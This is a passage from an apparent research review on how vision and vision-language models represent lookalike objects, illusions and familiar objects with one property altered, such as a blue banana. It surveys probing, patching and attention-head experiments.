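To test a category such as snakes, they averaged the differences for the other 15 categories, so no image of a snake influenced the direction. An image counted as a lookalike if its cosine with this direction was at least 0.22. This rule was right for 87.82% of the images, whereas always answering "lookalike" would be right for about 58%. Comparing each image with two texts, "A photo of a real snake" and "An image of an object that looks like a snake", gave 81%, the best result for any pair of texts. Mixing the direction into a single text raised accuracy to about 95%. (They report the threshold and the amounts of mixing that worked best, so accuracy on new images would probably be somewhat lower.)

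The direction worked on categories it didn't come from, which suggests that different kinds of lookalike share a feature in CLIP. Suppose the state for a toy snake is the sum of a vector for "snake" and a vector for "lookalike", and the state for a real snake is only the first. Subtracting the real snake's state from the toy's leaves "lookalike", and the same subtraction for dogs or cars leaves the same vector. If CLIP instead had an unrelated feature for every kind of toy, the differences for dogs and cars wouldn't help with snakes. CLIP probably falls between these two cases, because a category's own direction worked better for that category than the direction from the others.

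The 87.82% doesn't show that a toy snake's state carries "snake", since the rule never uses the category. A search experiment provides better evidence. Cohen and colleagues took images that CLIP had found in a large collection of web images, moved their vectors in small steps towards "real", and recorded each time a different image in the collection became the nearest. Crowd workers then judged whether each new image showed a real member of the category, a lookalike or something else. After one change, about half of the lookalikes had been replaced by real members, and after three nearly all had, although a few had left the category. So subtracting "lookalike" from a toy dog's state usually leaves something close to a real dog. We'd expect this if the state encoded the resembled category and, separately, that the image doesn't show a real instance.

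Adding the direction to the state also changed captions. For one image of a spider, a captioning model wrote "Handmade sculpture of a spider" after the change. The paper gives only four examples of this.

I am cautious about extending the result to hoses. Somebody made the toy snake to represent a snake, and its caption on the web probably contains the word "snake". CLIP learned from captions, so "snake" is part of a correct description of the toy, whereas a hose's caption contains "hose". The accidental resemblances in RoLA are closer to the hose, but the reported accuracies combine them with the toys and drawings.

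The direction may also partly encode a style or material, such as pencil lines or plastic. It can't just encode "man-made", because the real members include cars, bikes, houses and airplanes. A researcher could apply it to photographs of a coiled hose and a straight one. If the direction encodes "resembles something it isn't", the coiled hose should score higher, but if it encodes "toy or drawing", the two should score about the same. A higher score wouldn't identify what the hose resembles, so the researcher would also need to measure how strongly the model represents "snake" in the same photographs.

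### How brains and networks represent faces in objects

*Face pareidolia* is seeing a face in an object, such as a bell pepper or a coffee cup. People who see the face still know what the object is. Pareidolia is a useful analogy for the hose because a positive result could likewise be a representation that contains both the hose's real identity and a feature of the input it resembles.

Wardle and colleagues recorded the magnetic fields of 22 people's brains while they looked at 32 faces, 32 objects with illusory faces and 32 similar objects without them. Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, reanalysed these recordings with representational similarity analysis. They compared the brain data with two hypothetical tables of similarities. In the first, illusory faces are similar to real faces and different from objects, and in the second, the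 reverse. The correlation with the first table, controlling for the second, peaked at 0.08 about 165 milliseconds after the picture appeared. The correlation with the second peaked at 0.20 after 255 milliseconds and was the higher of the two from 130 milliseconds on. The brain's response to an illusory face therefore has a small face-like component that arises early, but it is mostly like the response to an object.

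Gupta and Dobs then trained five image networks of the same design on different tasks, without showing them any illusory faces in training. They compared 15 layers of each network with the same two tables. The highest correlations for four of the networks were:

| What the network learned to recognise | Illusory faces like real faces | Illusory faces like objects |
|---|---|---|
| 423 kinds of object | 0.31 (layer 13) | 0.43 (layer 13) |
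| 1,714 people's faces | 0.12 (layer 2) | 0.58 (layer 13) |
| Both | 0.25 (layer 14) | 0.36 (layer 13) |
| The same faces, with all objects as one class | 0.13 (layer 2) | 0.55 (layer 14) |

In the fifth network, which learned to distinguish kinds of object but treated all faces as one class, the face-like correlation was above 0.11 in every layer except the last. Learning to distinguish many kinds of object therefore seems to make illusory faces resemble real ones in the deeper layers, whereas training on faces alone separated them.

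I'm not sure how much these correlations show. Suppose a network put faces, illusory faces and ordinary objects in three equally distant groups, and both tables count two images of the same kind as similar. The correlation with each table would then be 0.74, even though the illusory faces would be no closer to real faces than the ordinary objects are. A more direct test is whether objects with illusory faces are closer to real faces than the matched objects are. For the hose, the equivalent test is whether coiled hoses are closer to snakes than straight hoses are.

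Some of the similarity also comes from simple image properties. When Gupta and Dobs matched the images on properties such as luminance, the illusory faces became less similar to real faces in the networks. Part of the effect is therefore a shared feature, one of the five explanations given earlier.

To estimate which parts of the illusory faces each network responded to, Gupta and Dobs replaced its final layer with a choice between "face" and "object", retrained its last few layers on other images, and tested how the result changed when they covered different parts of the illusory faces. In the network that had learned both tasks, 72% of the pixels around the "eyes" supported "face". In the network that had learned only objects, 42% of those pixels supported "face" and 56% supported "object", even though its deeper layers had a higher face-like correlation. So two networks can both represent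 an object as somewhat like a face while relying on different parts of the picture.

### Answers of "human" without a face

In *Seeing Faces in Things*, Hamilton, Stent and colleagues (2024) published about 5,000 photographs of illusory faces and tested a face detector on them. They scored it by average precision, which falls when the detector misses faces or raises false alarms. One version of the detector scored 9.8% after extra training on human faces, 16.7% after extra training on animal faces, and 33.9% after training on illusory faces. Learning a broader category made the detector more responsive to lookalikes it had never seen. By the same logic, a model that has learned many kinds of snake, worm and eel might respond more to hoses than one that has learned a single kind of snake, although nobody has shown this.

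With the same photographs, Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026), in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, tested whether a model's answer depends on the face-like arrangement. They asked six models to sort image regions into human, animal, cartoon, alien or other. For the main comparison they used 400 regions in which people had seen a face but not a human one, each with three controls from the same photograph. The first control was a piece of background. The second was the region itself, cut into an 8 × 8 grid of tiles and shuffled. The third was a plain patch of the region's average colour. The table gives the share of "human" answers when the instructions described the categories as kinds of face, such as "a human face" or "an animal face":

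| Model | Face-like region | Background | Shuffled | Plain colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.0% | 12.2% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 51.2% | 51.5% | 59.0% | 100% |
| SmolVLM | 4.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 18.8% | 28.2% | 86.0% | 31.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 43.8% | 50.5% | 86.8% | 86.8% |

LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL answered "human" at similar rates for the face-like regions, but of the two, only LLaVA-1.5's answers depended on the arrangement. Qwen2-VL also answered "human" for every plain patch. When Chen and colleagues asked it to describe 20 such patches, it described a person each time, and it answered "human" even when they gave it the instructions without an image. SmolVLM rarely answered "human", but when it did, the region nearly always had a face-like arrangement.

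These patterns changed with the instructions. When given only the five category names, LLaVA-1.5 answered "human" for 11.0% of the face-like regions and 16.8% of the backgrounds. When told that the picture might contain a face-like pattern and that "human" included human-like patterns, it answered "human" for 96.2% of the regions and 100% of the plain patches. The same pictures gave results that could be read as a failure to notice faces under the first instructions and a readiness to see them everywhere under the second.

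CLIP has a different problem because it selects the text that best matches the image, and the text for "other" was "none of the above", which describes nothing an image could match. Chen and colleagues then used four texts per category, with concrete descriptions for "other", such as a texture that is not a face. With these texts, CLIP ViT-B/32 classified 36.2% of the face-like regions, 22.0% of the shuffled ones and none of the plain patches as "human".

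Chen and colleagues compared states directly only in the sixth model, an image classifier without text. They assigned each region to the category whose average state was nearest. This was "human" for 5.0% of the face-like regions and 9.0% of the backgrounds, while most of the face-like regions were nearest to a non-human kind of face. This suggests that other models' frequent "human" answers may be due more to the word "face", which mostly refers to human faces in captions, than to the pictures. But models can differ for many reasons, so a comparison within one model would be stronger evidence.

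### Patterns that a model imposes on noise

Part of a model's internal state may have nothing to do with the input. In *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026) widen the term "pareidolia" to cover this. They tested DINO, DINOv2 and DINOv3, three families of vision models that learn from unlabelled images, on white noise, in which every pixel is random and independent of its neighbours. If the states reflected only the input, those of neighbouring patches would be no more alike than those of distant ones.

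They examined the vectors that the last layer uses to match patches with each other, and found the directions along which these vectors varied most. Along a few of these directions, neighbouring patches had similar values, which formed smooth waves or grids across the image. To find out how much of the response was the same for every noise image, they used eight of them and calculated

κ = (*A* · *B*) / *E*,

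where *A* is the average response to four of the images, *B* is the average response to the other four, and *E* is the average squared size of a response. If κ is 1, the model responds identically to all noise, and if it is 0, nothing recurs. The recurring pattern was faint in DINO's last layer and strong in those of DINOv2 and DINOv3.

These directions also matter for ordinary photographs. In the medium-sized DINOv2, 8% of the directions accounted for 53% of the variation between patches, and in the DINOv3 of the same size, 2% accounted for 65%, so they dominate any comparison of patches by cosine similarity. Lin and colleagues used such comparisons to locate objects in photographs. With DINOv3, they located an object correctly in 42.5% of one set of photographs, and in 68.1% after reducing the variation along these directions to an ordinary level.

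All the models had strong patterns of this kind in their early and middle layers. In DINO the pattern faded towards the final layers, but it persisted in models that had also been trained to predict the states of hidden patches. To test whether this task was the cause, Lin and colleagues trained models that differed only in whether their training included it, and the pattern faded only in those trained without it. They suggest that training a model to fill in missing content produces strong expectations, which then appear in its representations even when the image lacks the expected content.

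These patterns show why a snake reading needs a baseline from the same patch, though they contain no faces and are not evidence that a model mistakes one object for another. If, to use invented numbers, the snake reading at the centre of the image were 1.0 for a coiled hose and 0.8 for white noise, most of the hose's reading might come from the model itself. Photographing a coiled and a straight hose in the same place and subtracting one reading from the other would remove this contribution, if it simply adds to the rest.

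### Pictures that resemble illusions

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length seem unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. A drawing with the same arrowheads but lines of clearly different lengths resembles the illusion, but people judge it correctly. In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) made such lookalikes for ten well-known illusions. For the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit, the lookalike was an ordinary duck. He also made control images for nine of the ten, such as lines without arrowheads, to check that the models could answer the basic question.

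Ullman showed the pictures to eight models and scored each answer by whether it matched a human response. For the lookalikes and controls, this meant reporting what was there. The three leading models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro, treated most of the lookalikes as illusions. The other five had mixed results, which Ullman attributes to generally poor performance rather than better perception. When he added "In the following visual illusion" to the question, the three leading models treated all or nearly all of the lookalikes as illusions.

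The controls caused trouble as well. The leading models described some of these plain pictures as illusions, although Ullman hadn't designed them to resemble any. The models may therefore have associated the question itself with illusions. "Are the horizontal lines crooked or straight?" is a question that people mostly ask about a picture when there is some trick to it. (*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) applies Ullman's design to language, with ordinary questions written in the form of riddles.)

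Models from 2025 still had this weakness. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, tested 15 models on 27 illusions. They altered each illusion by varying amounts so that the correct answer was reversed, for example by changing the length of a line, and they made matching versions without the elements that cause the illusion. They asked each question in two opposite forms, such as "same?" and "different?", and counted a picture as correct only if both answers were right. GPT-5's results were:

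| | Original | Altered | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the illusion's pattern | 91.72% | 4.45% | 87.27 points |
| Without it | 96.55% | 52.24% | 44.31 points |

The first fall is 1.97 times the second, which Sun and colleagues interpret as memory overriding visual input. The pattern clearly causes more errors, but GPT-5 also failed on nearly half of the altered pictures without it, so some of its errors probably come from missing small differences or from a general tendency to answer "same". The ratio was 1.30 for Gemini-2.5-Flash and below 1 for all the Qwen models. Sun and colleagues attribute the low ratios to weak visual processing, so the same wrong answer can have different causes in different models.

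The most recent results are better. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, with and without reasoning before the answer. He drew 300 new images of 25 illusions, including versions with the misleading elements reversed and controls without them. On controls with a real difference of 10%, such as one line being longer, Sonnet chose the correct side in at least 99% of cases, as did Haiku with reasoning. Haiku without reasoning did so in 77%. These controls are easier than Ullman's lookalikes because they have no arrowheads or similar elements, so the results don't establish that the newer models would pass Ullman's test.

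The wording of the question strongly affected the answers. When Watanabe asked which line was actually longer, Sonnet gave the illusory answer at most 0.6% of the time. When he told the models that the lines were equal and asked which looked longer "even so", the illusory answers returned, at rates of 71 to 89% depending on the model and setting.

Some of these answers did depend on the picture. Reversing the misleading elements should switch an illusory answer to the other side but leave a habitual answer of "top" unchanged. Watanabe therefore calculated what share of the answers that named a side followed the misleading elements, where 50% means no relation. For Sonnet with reasoning, the share was 81% with the neutral question and 85% after he had told it the truth.

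Other answers depended only on recognising the figure, a clear case of associated knowledge. In the Kanizsa illusion, three notched discs make people see a triangle that isn't drawn. When Watanabe turned the notches outwards, which removes the illusion, the models still reported a triangle in 90 to 100% of cases. Sonnet did so more often than for the real illusion. In an earlier check, summaries of the models' reasoning included the illusion's name and typical answer before the models answered.

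### From answers to states

For an outlet that looks like a face, the argument from a model's answer to its internal state goes as follows:

1. The model answers "human face" more often for the outlet than for controls without the face-like arrangement.
2. Only a face feature in the outlet's state could produce this difference.
3. Therefore the outlet's state carries a face feature.

Premise 1 is false for Qwen2-VL, whose answer is "human" at least as often for the controls. It is true for LLaVA-1.5 when the categories are kinds of face, but not with the other two wordings. Where it is true, the states must differ in a way that depends on the arrangement, because the model has access to the picture only through those states. Premise 2 is a stronger claim, and I think the available labels are the main reason to doubt it.

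Suppose that we ask a model two questions about a hose and some controls, and count how often it answers "snake":

| Input (invented) | "What is on the grass?" | "Which animal is on the grass?" |
|---|---|---|
| Coiled hose | 3% | 70% |
| Straight hose | 0% | 40% |
| Shuffled hose | 0% | 40% |
| Plain green patch | 0% | 40% |

The model answers "snake" to the second question 40% of the time even for a green patch, so 40 points of the result are a default. The other 30 depend on the coils. But the question rules out "hose", so the model could answer "snake" from "long", "coiled" and "green" alone, as a verbaliser could. The labels then turn a shared feature into the name of another category. Similarly, LLaVA-1.5's state might encode two round things above a wide one, and "a human face" might be the closest of the five descriptions.

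The first question lets the model answer "hose", so its 3% is harder to explain away, although a coil of flat ribbon might also get 3%. It would be best to report both questions and to include an answer that describes what the hose is, such as "a garden object", because CLIP's results show that "none of the above" may not be enough.

Some wrong answers about illusions may be cognitive failures like those in the driving scenes, where the state contained the right information. When a model says two lines of clearly different lengths are equal because they have arrowheads, its state may carry both the accurate label "Müller-Lyer figure" and the difference in length. The answer would then depend on which the later layers use. Watanabe's results fit this account, because the models gave either the physical or the illusory answer about the same pictures, depending on the question. Sun and colleagues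 plotted the states of Qwen2.5-VL-72B for their altered images, and the plot clearly separated different amounts of alteration. So at least some of the visual change reached the model's states, even though the Qwen models' answers often failed to reflect it.

A model's answer can't reliably show that a feature is absent either, because a feature can change the logits without changing the answer. SmolVLM put nearly nine in ten of the illusory faces in "other", but it may still have represented face features in them. For the hose, the logits for "snake" and "rabbit" are therefore more informative than the answer, although they also depend on the wording.

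A researcher can keep the question's wording from affecting the measurement by putting the picture first, because most language models process a prompt from left to right. Chen and colleagues suggest combining their test with an analysis of internal representations. A researcher could do this by training a probe on real faces and other objects, then applying it at the image positions for their illusory faces, shuffled regions and plain patches. If the probe's face reading for Qwen2-VL is low on a plain patch, the model's answer of "human" must come from later processing. If the reading for LLaVA-1.5 is higher on intact regions than on shuffled ones, the model's state carries something face-like, even with wordings that hide this in its answers. Patching the states from an intact region into the run on its shuffled version would then test whether this face-like content raises the probability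 of "human".

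## Familiar objects with one property changed

In a picture of a blue banana or a five-legged dog, the category is clear, and only one property differs from what a model has learned to expect. Suppose a VLM answers that the blue banana is yellow. It may have failed to detect the blue, in which case none of its internal states encode it. If they do encode "blue", two accounts could explain the answer. On an *early account*, the visual part of the state already carries "yellow", because the vision encoder has learned to link that colour with the shape of a banana. On a *late account*, the visual part carries only "banana" and "blue", and the language model supplies "yellow" from its stored knowledge when answering. The usual colour is associated knowledge on both accounts, but it is part of the model's visual representation of the banana only on the early one.

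### Counting what is usually there

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) asked five VLMs, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to count parts of familiar things with a part added or missing. The pictures included three-legged birds, five-legged mammals, a sports logo with four stripes instead of three, and game boards with an extra row. The models answered every question about the unaltered versions correctly. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the usual version. Accuracy was 2.12% for the 91 animals with an extra leg.

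A linear probe on vision encoders identified the number of legs with 95.26% accuracy, so the encoders apparently captured the extra leg. But the five models are proprietary, so the probe must have used encoders from other models. It may also have picked up traces of the editing. Vo and colleagues also removed the backgrounds, which raised average accuracy to 38.14%. They think the background encourages the usual answer by helping the model recognise the subject, but removing it may also make the parts easier to find.

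Some of these tasks, such as counting the lines on a Go board, are hard even without a misleading expectation. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses small numbers. It has 554 pairs of pictures, each pair differing in the number of one part, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. People chose the right number for 98.9% of the ordinary pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones. Sixteen VLMs averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones.

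The models gave the usual count for 39.1% of the altered pictures and another wrong number for 11.4%, so 77% of their errors matched the usual count. The questions were multiple choice with four options, so random errors would sometimes match the usual count too. But when the models had to supply the number themselves, they still gave the usual count 39.3% of the time.

The models wrongly gave the usual count for 64 to 67% of the pictures with parts removed, compared with 22 to 36% of those with parts added. We'd expect this if the models default to the usual count unless a picture gives strong evidence against it, because a missing leg leaves little to see.

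Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the questions made almost no difference, so recognising the subject in the picture was apparently enough for the models to give the usual count. Blurring everything except the counted parts raised accuracy by only 4.3 points, perhaps because a leg or a feather is often enough to identify the animal.

Alzahrani and colleagues conclude that the models have the visual evidence but underuse it. They measured attention from the last position of the prompt to the image patches showing the altered part. This attention was 35.2% higher for correct than for incorrect answers in Qwen3-VL-8B, and 19.6% higher in Gemma-3-4B. The difference might arise because parts that are easier to see both receive more attention and are easier to count, so they also increased the attention to these patches artificially. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.3 points across 14 models.

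That gain suggests that the patches contained usable information, since the change added nothing to the picture. But it is less than a tenth of the 42.1-point fall between ordinary and altered pictures. It is also the best result from 12 settings for each model. If the settings had no effect and their scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 12 would still gain about 1.6 points on average. The experiment therefore supports the "present but underused" explanation for some of the errors, but does not show how many others come from failing to encode the part or to count it.

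### Two questions about the same picture

Golovanevsky and colleagues, who developed NOTICE, also created Visual-Counterfact, a dataset of pictures of familiar objects with an unusual colour or size. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) used 469 of its recoloured objects to test five models from three families. They asked two questions about each picture, for example "What color is this strawberry here?" and "What color is a strawberry usually?"

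The models named the seen colour correctly at least 86% of the time. With an ordinary picture, they also named the usual colour correctly more than 91% of the time. With a picture of a blue strawberry, however, their accuracy on the usual colour fell to between 17.7% and 55.7%, because they often answered "blue". This is the reverse of the counting errors, where the models gave the usual answer instead of the seen one. The difference may be because most patches of a blue strawberry show its colour, while only a few patches of a five-legged dog show the extra leg.

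The next experiments used only pictures for which a model had answered both questions correctly. For Qwen2.5-VL 3B, the least accurate model on the usual colour, that leaves at most 83 of the 469 pictures. For each picture, Lietzow and colleagues ran the model on both questions and patched the states at the last position from each run into the other. Because both runs used the same picture, the patch transferred only the differences caused by changing the question.

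Patching took effect mostly in the second half of each model. Copying states from the "here" run into the "usually" run should change "red" to "blue". It flipped half of the answers 3 to 19 layers earlier than copying in the opposite direction did. Lietzow and colleagues infer that the seen colour is the default and the usual colour requires additional computation.

They then patched individual attention heads. Between 2.5% and 4.8% of the heads stood out, and most of these were in the second half of the network. In a further test, they set the outputs of the heads that promoted the donor run's answer to zero, all at once:

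| Model | Correct about the usual colour of a recoloured object | Usual-colour answers flipped by removing the heads | Seen-colour answers flipped by removing the heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 17.7% | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 55.7% | 68.4% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 21.7% | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 32.4% | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 44.6% | 88.7% | 1.7% |

So these heads are necessary for most of the usual-colour answers and few of the seen-colour ones. Lietzow and colleagues' patching results don't support their claim that the heads are also sufficient to restore the usual answer. Copying one head's output from the "here" run into the "usually" run changed between 26.9% and 74.0% of the answers to the seen colour. Copying in the opposite direction, which tests whether a head can restore the usual answer, changed at most 2.6%.

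Most of these heads probably don't carry a colour. When Lietzow and colleagues translated the heads' outputs into words with the logit lens, only a few late heads clearly produced colour words, and most of the others produced none. In Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the heads put an average of 19 to 24 percentage points more of their attention on the image when the question was about the seen colour. They seem to control which source the model uses. Removing them may therefore turn "red" into "blue" because the model loses the effect of the word "usually", even if "red" is still available elsewhere in the network.

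The asymmetry also depends partly on how the researchers selected the heads. When they kept the question fixed and changed the picture, they found heads whose removal flipped 1.8 to 40.6% of the seen-colour answers. Lietzow and colleagues suggest testing both questions with both pictures in a single experiment. A head that helps resolve the conflict should have an extra effect when the question is about the usual colour and the picture shows a different colour.

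The same pattern appeared for other kinds of oddity, such as a cube-shaped watermelon. Removing the heads selected on those pictures flipped 38.1 to 59.3% of the usual answers and 3.7 to 14.3% of the seen ones. But each model had only 17 to 33 usable pictures, and the difference was not statistically significant in LLaVA-NeXT.

### Components that favour one answer

In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) had already traced similar conflicts to a few attention heads. They gave LLaVA-NeXT and Gemma 3 an odd picture and an unfinished sentence. From the text "The wolf is howling at the" alone, LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a probability of 78%. With a picture of a wolf howling at the sun, "moon" fell to 17% and "sun" became the most likely of the candidate words, at 26%.

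Ortu and colleagues applied the logit lens to each component's output at the last position. The attention components tended to favour the word that matched the picture, while the *MLPs*, which process each position separately, more often favoured the usual word, especially in the upper layers. In LLaVA-NeXT, the 20 heads that most favoured the picture placed 61% of their attention on it, compared with 29% for the 20 heads that most favoured the usual word.

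To test whether these heads affected the output, the researchers weakened the picture-favouring heads' attention to the image and strengthened the other heads' attention to the text. LLaVA-NeXT then preferred the usual word in 74% of cases, up from 27%. The reverse change lowered the figure to 16%, and adjusting 100 random heads in the same way made little difference. Weakening the picture-favouring heads did not change accuracy on a standard test of whether objects are present in an image, so the heads aren't needed for all visual tasks.

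In another test, they blanked the image patches that the picture-favouring heads attended to most. Preference for the usual word rose and levelled off at around 80%, while blanking random patches had little effect. So "moon" doesn't depend on the patches that show the sun. But the sentence alone is enough to produce "moon", so we can't tell from this experiment whether the patches showing the wolf also carry "moon".

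### What each model expects

Without an image, a particular model may not give the answer that people consider usual. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) report in *Seeing is Believing* that different models agree on less than 80% of questions when they answer without an image. Their benchmark, ViSiP-Bench, has 4,500 multiple-choice questions about photographs and synthetic images of rare but possible scenes, such as water that appears to flow upward in a magic show.

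Ma and colleagues asked each of 24 models every question without the image and then with it. For the questions where a model's answer without the image was wrong for that image, they counted how often the model repeated that answer when given the image. This *prior adherence rate* ranged from 26.01% for GPT-5.5 to 72.11% for the smallest LLaVA-OneVision model. The overall rate mostly falls with model size, for instance from 51.51% to 30.04% between the 2B and 38B versions of InternVL3.5, although Ma and colleagues say that scale doesn't resolve the problem.

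For models that reveal their probabilities, they also measured how far the picture moved the model towards the correct answer. If *p*(blind) and *p*(seen) are the probabilities of that answer without and with the picture, the *visual information gain* is, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

ln(*p*(seen) / (1 − *p*(seen))) − ln(*p*(blind) / (1 − *p*(blind))).

Suppose a picture of a blue banana raises a model's probability of answering "blue" from 0.05 to 0.40, while the probability of "yellow" is 0.55. The log-odds of "blue" rise by about 2.5, but the model's most likely answer is still "yellow".

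Asking the model to reason doesn't reliably solve the problem. When Ma and colleagues told Qwen3-VL-8B to reason step by step, its adherence rate rose from 42.67% to 47.71%. *CounterCount* used different models and methods, and found that turning on the reasoning modes of four models raised accuracy on altered pictures by an average of 3.8 points.

ViSiP-Bench records only answers and probabilities, so it can't show where an expectation enters the model. But its blind question is a useful first step for a study of internal states. If a model associates bananas with green, a search for "yellow" in its internal state for a blue banana could fail even though the state carries the expected colour.

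### Where the usual property enters

The early account predicts a higher reading for "yellow" in the vision encoder's output, while the late account predicts a rise only in the language model. Image positions inside the language model are an intermediate case, because the model's layers can write stored knowledge into them.

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, tracked the seen and usual colours of 493 recoloured objects from Visual-Counterfact through the layers of ten VLMs. They asked each model for the colour of the object in the picture and applied the logit lens to the last position at every layer. They then found the *crossover*, the first layer at which the seen colour scored higher than the usual one and still did at the next layer. In the seven smaller models, the crossover came on average between 36% and 71% of the way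 through the layers.

Before the crossover, the usual colour often has the higher score. This may not support the early account, because the question contained the object's name, and the word "banana" could raise the score for "yellow" before much information from the picture reaches the last position. Repeating the test with "this object" in place of the name, as Alzahrani and colleagues did for counting, would help rule that out.

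Nooralahzadeh and colleagues then tested whether the failures came from weak encoding of the colour shown. They counted a picture as a failure if the usual colour had the higher score in the last layer. In the seven smaller models, probes for the altered property reached an AUC of at least 0.865 by a tenth of the way through the model. AUC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The probes were about equally confident on successes and failures, with differences below 0.03.

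A second measure was the distance between the states for the altered picture and its ordinary version. In six of the ten models, this distance did not differ significantly between successes and failures. In three others, it was larger for failures, the opposite of what weak encoding would predict. Only LLaVA-v1.5 7B matched that prediction, with a distance 20% larger for successes.

In most cases, these results make it unlikely that the model simply failed to see the colour, but the distance reflects every difference between two pictures, including traces of the recolouring. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues concede that probes trained on specific attribute labels would be a more targeted test of whether the states encode the colour itself. Their definition of failure also differs from a wrong answer. In LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL2, the seen colour ranked on average between 69th and 559th among possible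 next tokens, so the models were often about to produce some other word.

They also report that the gap between the two colours' final scores predicts a model's success rate, with a rank correlation of 0.847 across seven models. They count a success whenever that gap favours the seen colour, so this result is close to true by definition and does little to explain what produced the gap.

To find where the model still reads the colour, they copied states from the run on an ordinary picture into the run on its recoloured version, at a layer chosen from the crossover analysis. Copying all positions changed the answer from the seen colour to the usual one in 60 to 84% of cases, depending on the model. Copying only the image positions was nearly as effective in most models, but in Qwen2-VL 7B it had only 70% of the effect of copying all positions. Copying only the text positions changed at most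 2% of the answers.

So at this depth, the later layers still get most of their colour information from the image positions. But the "yellow" in the patched run came from a picture of a yellow banana, so the experiment doesn't show that the blue banana's own state carried "yellow". Similarly, copying in a snake's states wouldn't show that the hose's state carried "snake". No answer changed from the usual colour to the seen one, which is unsurprising because the donor picture shows the usual colour.

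Copying only the last position changed almost nothing, and Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that this common method fails for VLMs. But it worked well for Lietzow and colleagues, who changed the question and kept the picture, so the image positions held nothing that conflicted with the patch. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues left the image positions unpatched, so these still encoded a blue banana, and later layers could get "blue" from them again. Lietzow and colleagues also patched much later layers, where the last position already contains most of the answer.

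Three results favour the late account. Removing late attention heads prevents most of the usual-colour answers, and the upper MLPs tend to favour the usual word. Zhou and colleagues' edited animals, described earlier, affected the scores in early and middle layers without much effect on the output. But both head studies examined only the last position, and their results would look much the same if the late heads retrieved a "yellow" that was already present at the image positions. None of these experiments tested whether the vision encoder's output already carries the usual colour, and finding it there would directly support the early account.

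Such a measurement needs a second object that has the same altered colour but a different usual one. Suppose we take readings at the encoder's output for a blue banana and an equally blue strawberry:

| Picture (invented) | Yellow reading | Red reading | Yellow minus red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue banana | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Blue strawberry | 0.4 | 1.0 | −0.6 |

The blue contributes equally to both rows, so it cancels when we subtract −0.6 from 0.6. The difference of 1.2 depends on the kind of fruit. If the encoder carried nothing related to the fruits' usual colours, this difference would be about zero. We should estimate the colour directions from objects without a usual colour, such as painted blocks, because a "yellow" direction estimated from bananas and lemons would respond to their shapes.

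A positive difference could still be interference, because bananas are usually yellow and the encoder may have learned overlapping directions for "banana" and "yellow". A researcher can test whether the model uses the yellow component by removing it from the encoder's output and comparing the final scores for "yellow" and "red". If the score for "yellow" falls relative to "red", and removing equally large components for unrelated colours doesn't do the same, some of the usual colour came from the visual part of the state. If nothing changes, the language model may have supplied the usual colour, or other features such as "banana" may have restored it.

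## Several objects or words in one input

A photograph may contain both a hose and a real snake. A snake feature in the hose's state could then come either from the hose's resemblance to a snake or from the patches that show the real one, because attention moves information between patches.

A researcher can separate the two sources by varying the hose's posture and the animal lying a short distance away. These invented numbers are snake readings at the hose's patches:

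| | Rabbit nearby | Snake nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Straight hose | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Coiled hose | 0.5 | 1.2 |

When the hose is next to the rabbit, coiling it adds 0.3 to its reading, which can't come from a snake in the picture. Replacing the rabbit with a snake adds 0.4 to the straight hose's reading, although the hose looks no more like a snake than before. If the two effects added up, the reading for the coiled hose near the snake would be 0.9. The 0.3 beyond that would suggest that features move more easily between objects that resemble each other.

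### Binding

*Binding* means keeping track of which feature belongs to which object. An *illusory conjunction* is an error that combines features of different objects, such as reporting a brown hose when the picture shows a green hose and a brown snake. A model that reports a snake when the picture shows only a hose on a lawn makes a different error, because it adds something that isn't in the picture. Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) explain in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* that people make binding errors when they have to process a scene quickly, and avoid them by attending to one object at a time.

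Whether binding is difficult depends on the code. A *compositional* code builds each object from reusable parts, so the state for a green hose is "green" plus "hose". If a model adds up the states of all the objects, a green hose and a brown snake give

green + hose + brown + snake,

which is also the sum for a brown hose and a green snake. A *conjunctive* code has a separate direction for each combination, such as "green hose", so the two pictures have different sums. But it needs 64 directions for eight colours and eight shapes, where a compositional code needs 16, and nothing it learns about green hoses carries over to green snakes.

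Haputhanthri and colleagues tested whether three VLMs use a compositional or a conjunctive code. They showed each model single letters in 16 combinations of colour and shape, and compared the similarities between the resulting states with two ideal tables. In the compositional table, objects that share one feature are moderately similar, while in the conjunctive table every combination is distinct. The correlations with the compositional and conjunctive tables, respectively, were 0.93 and 0.63 for Qwen2.5-VL, 0.83 and 0.56 for LLaVA-1.5, and 0.62 and 0.46 for Gemma 3.

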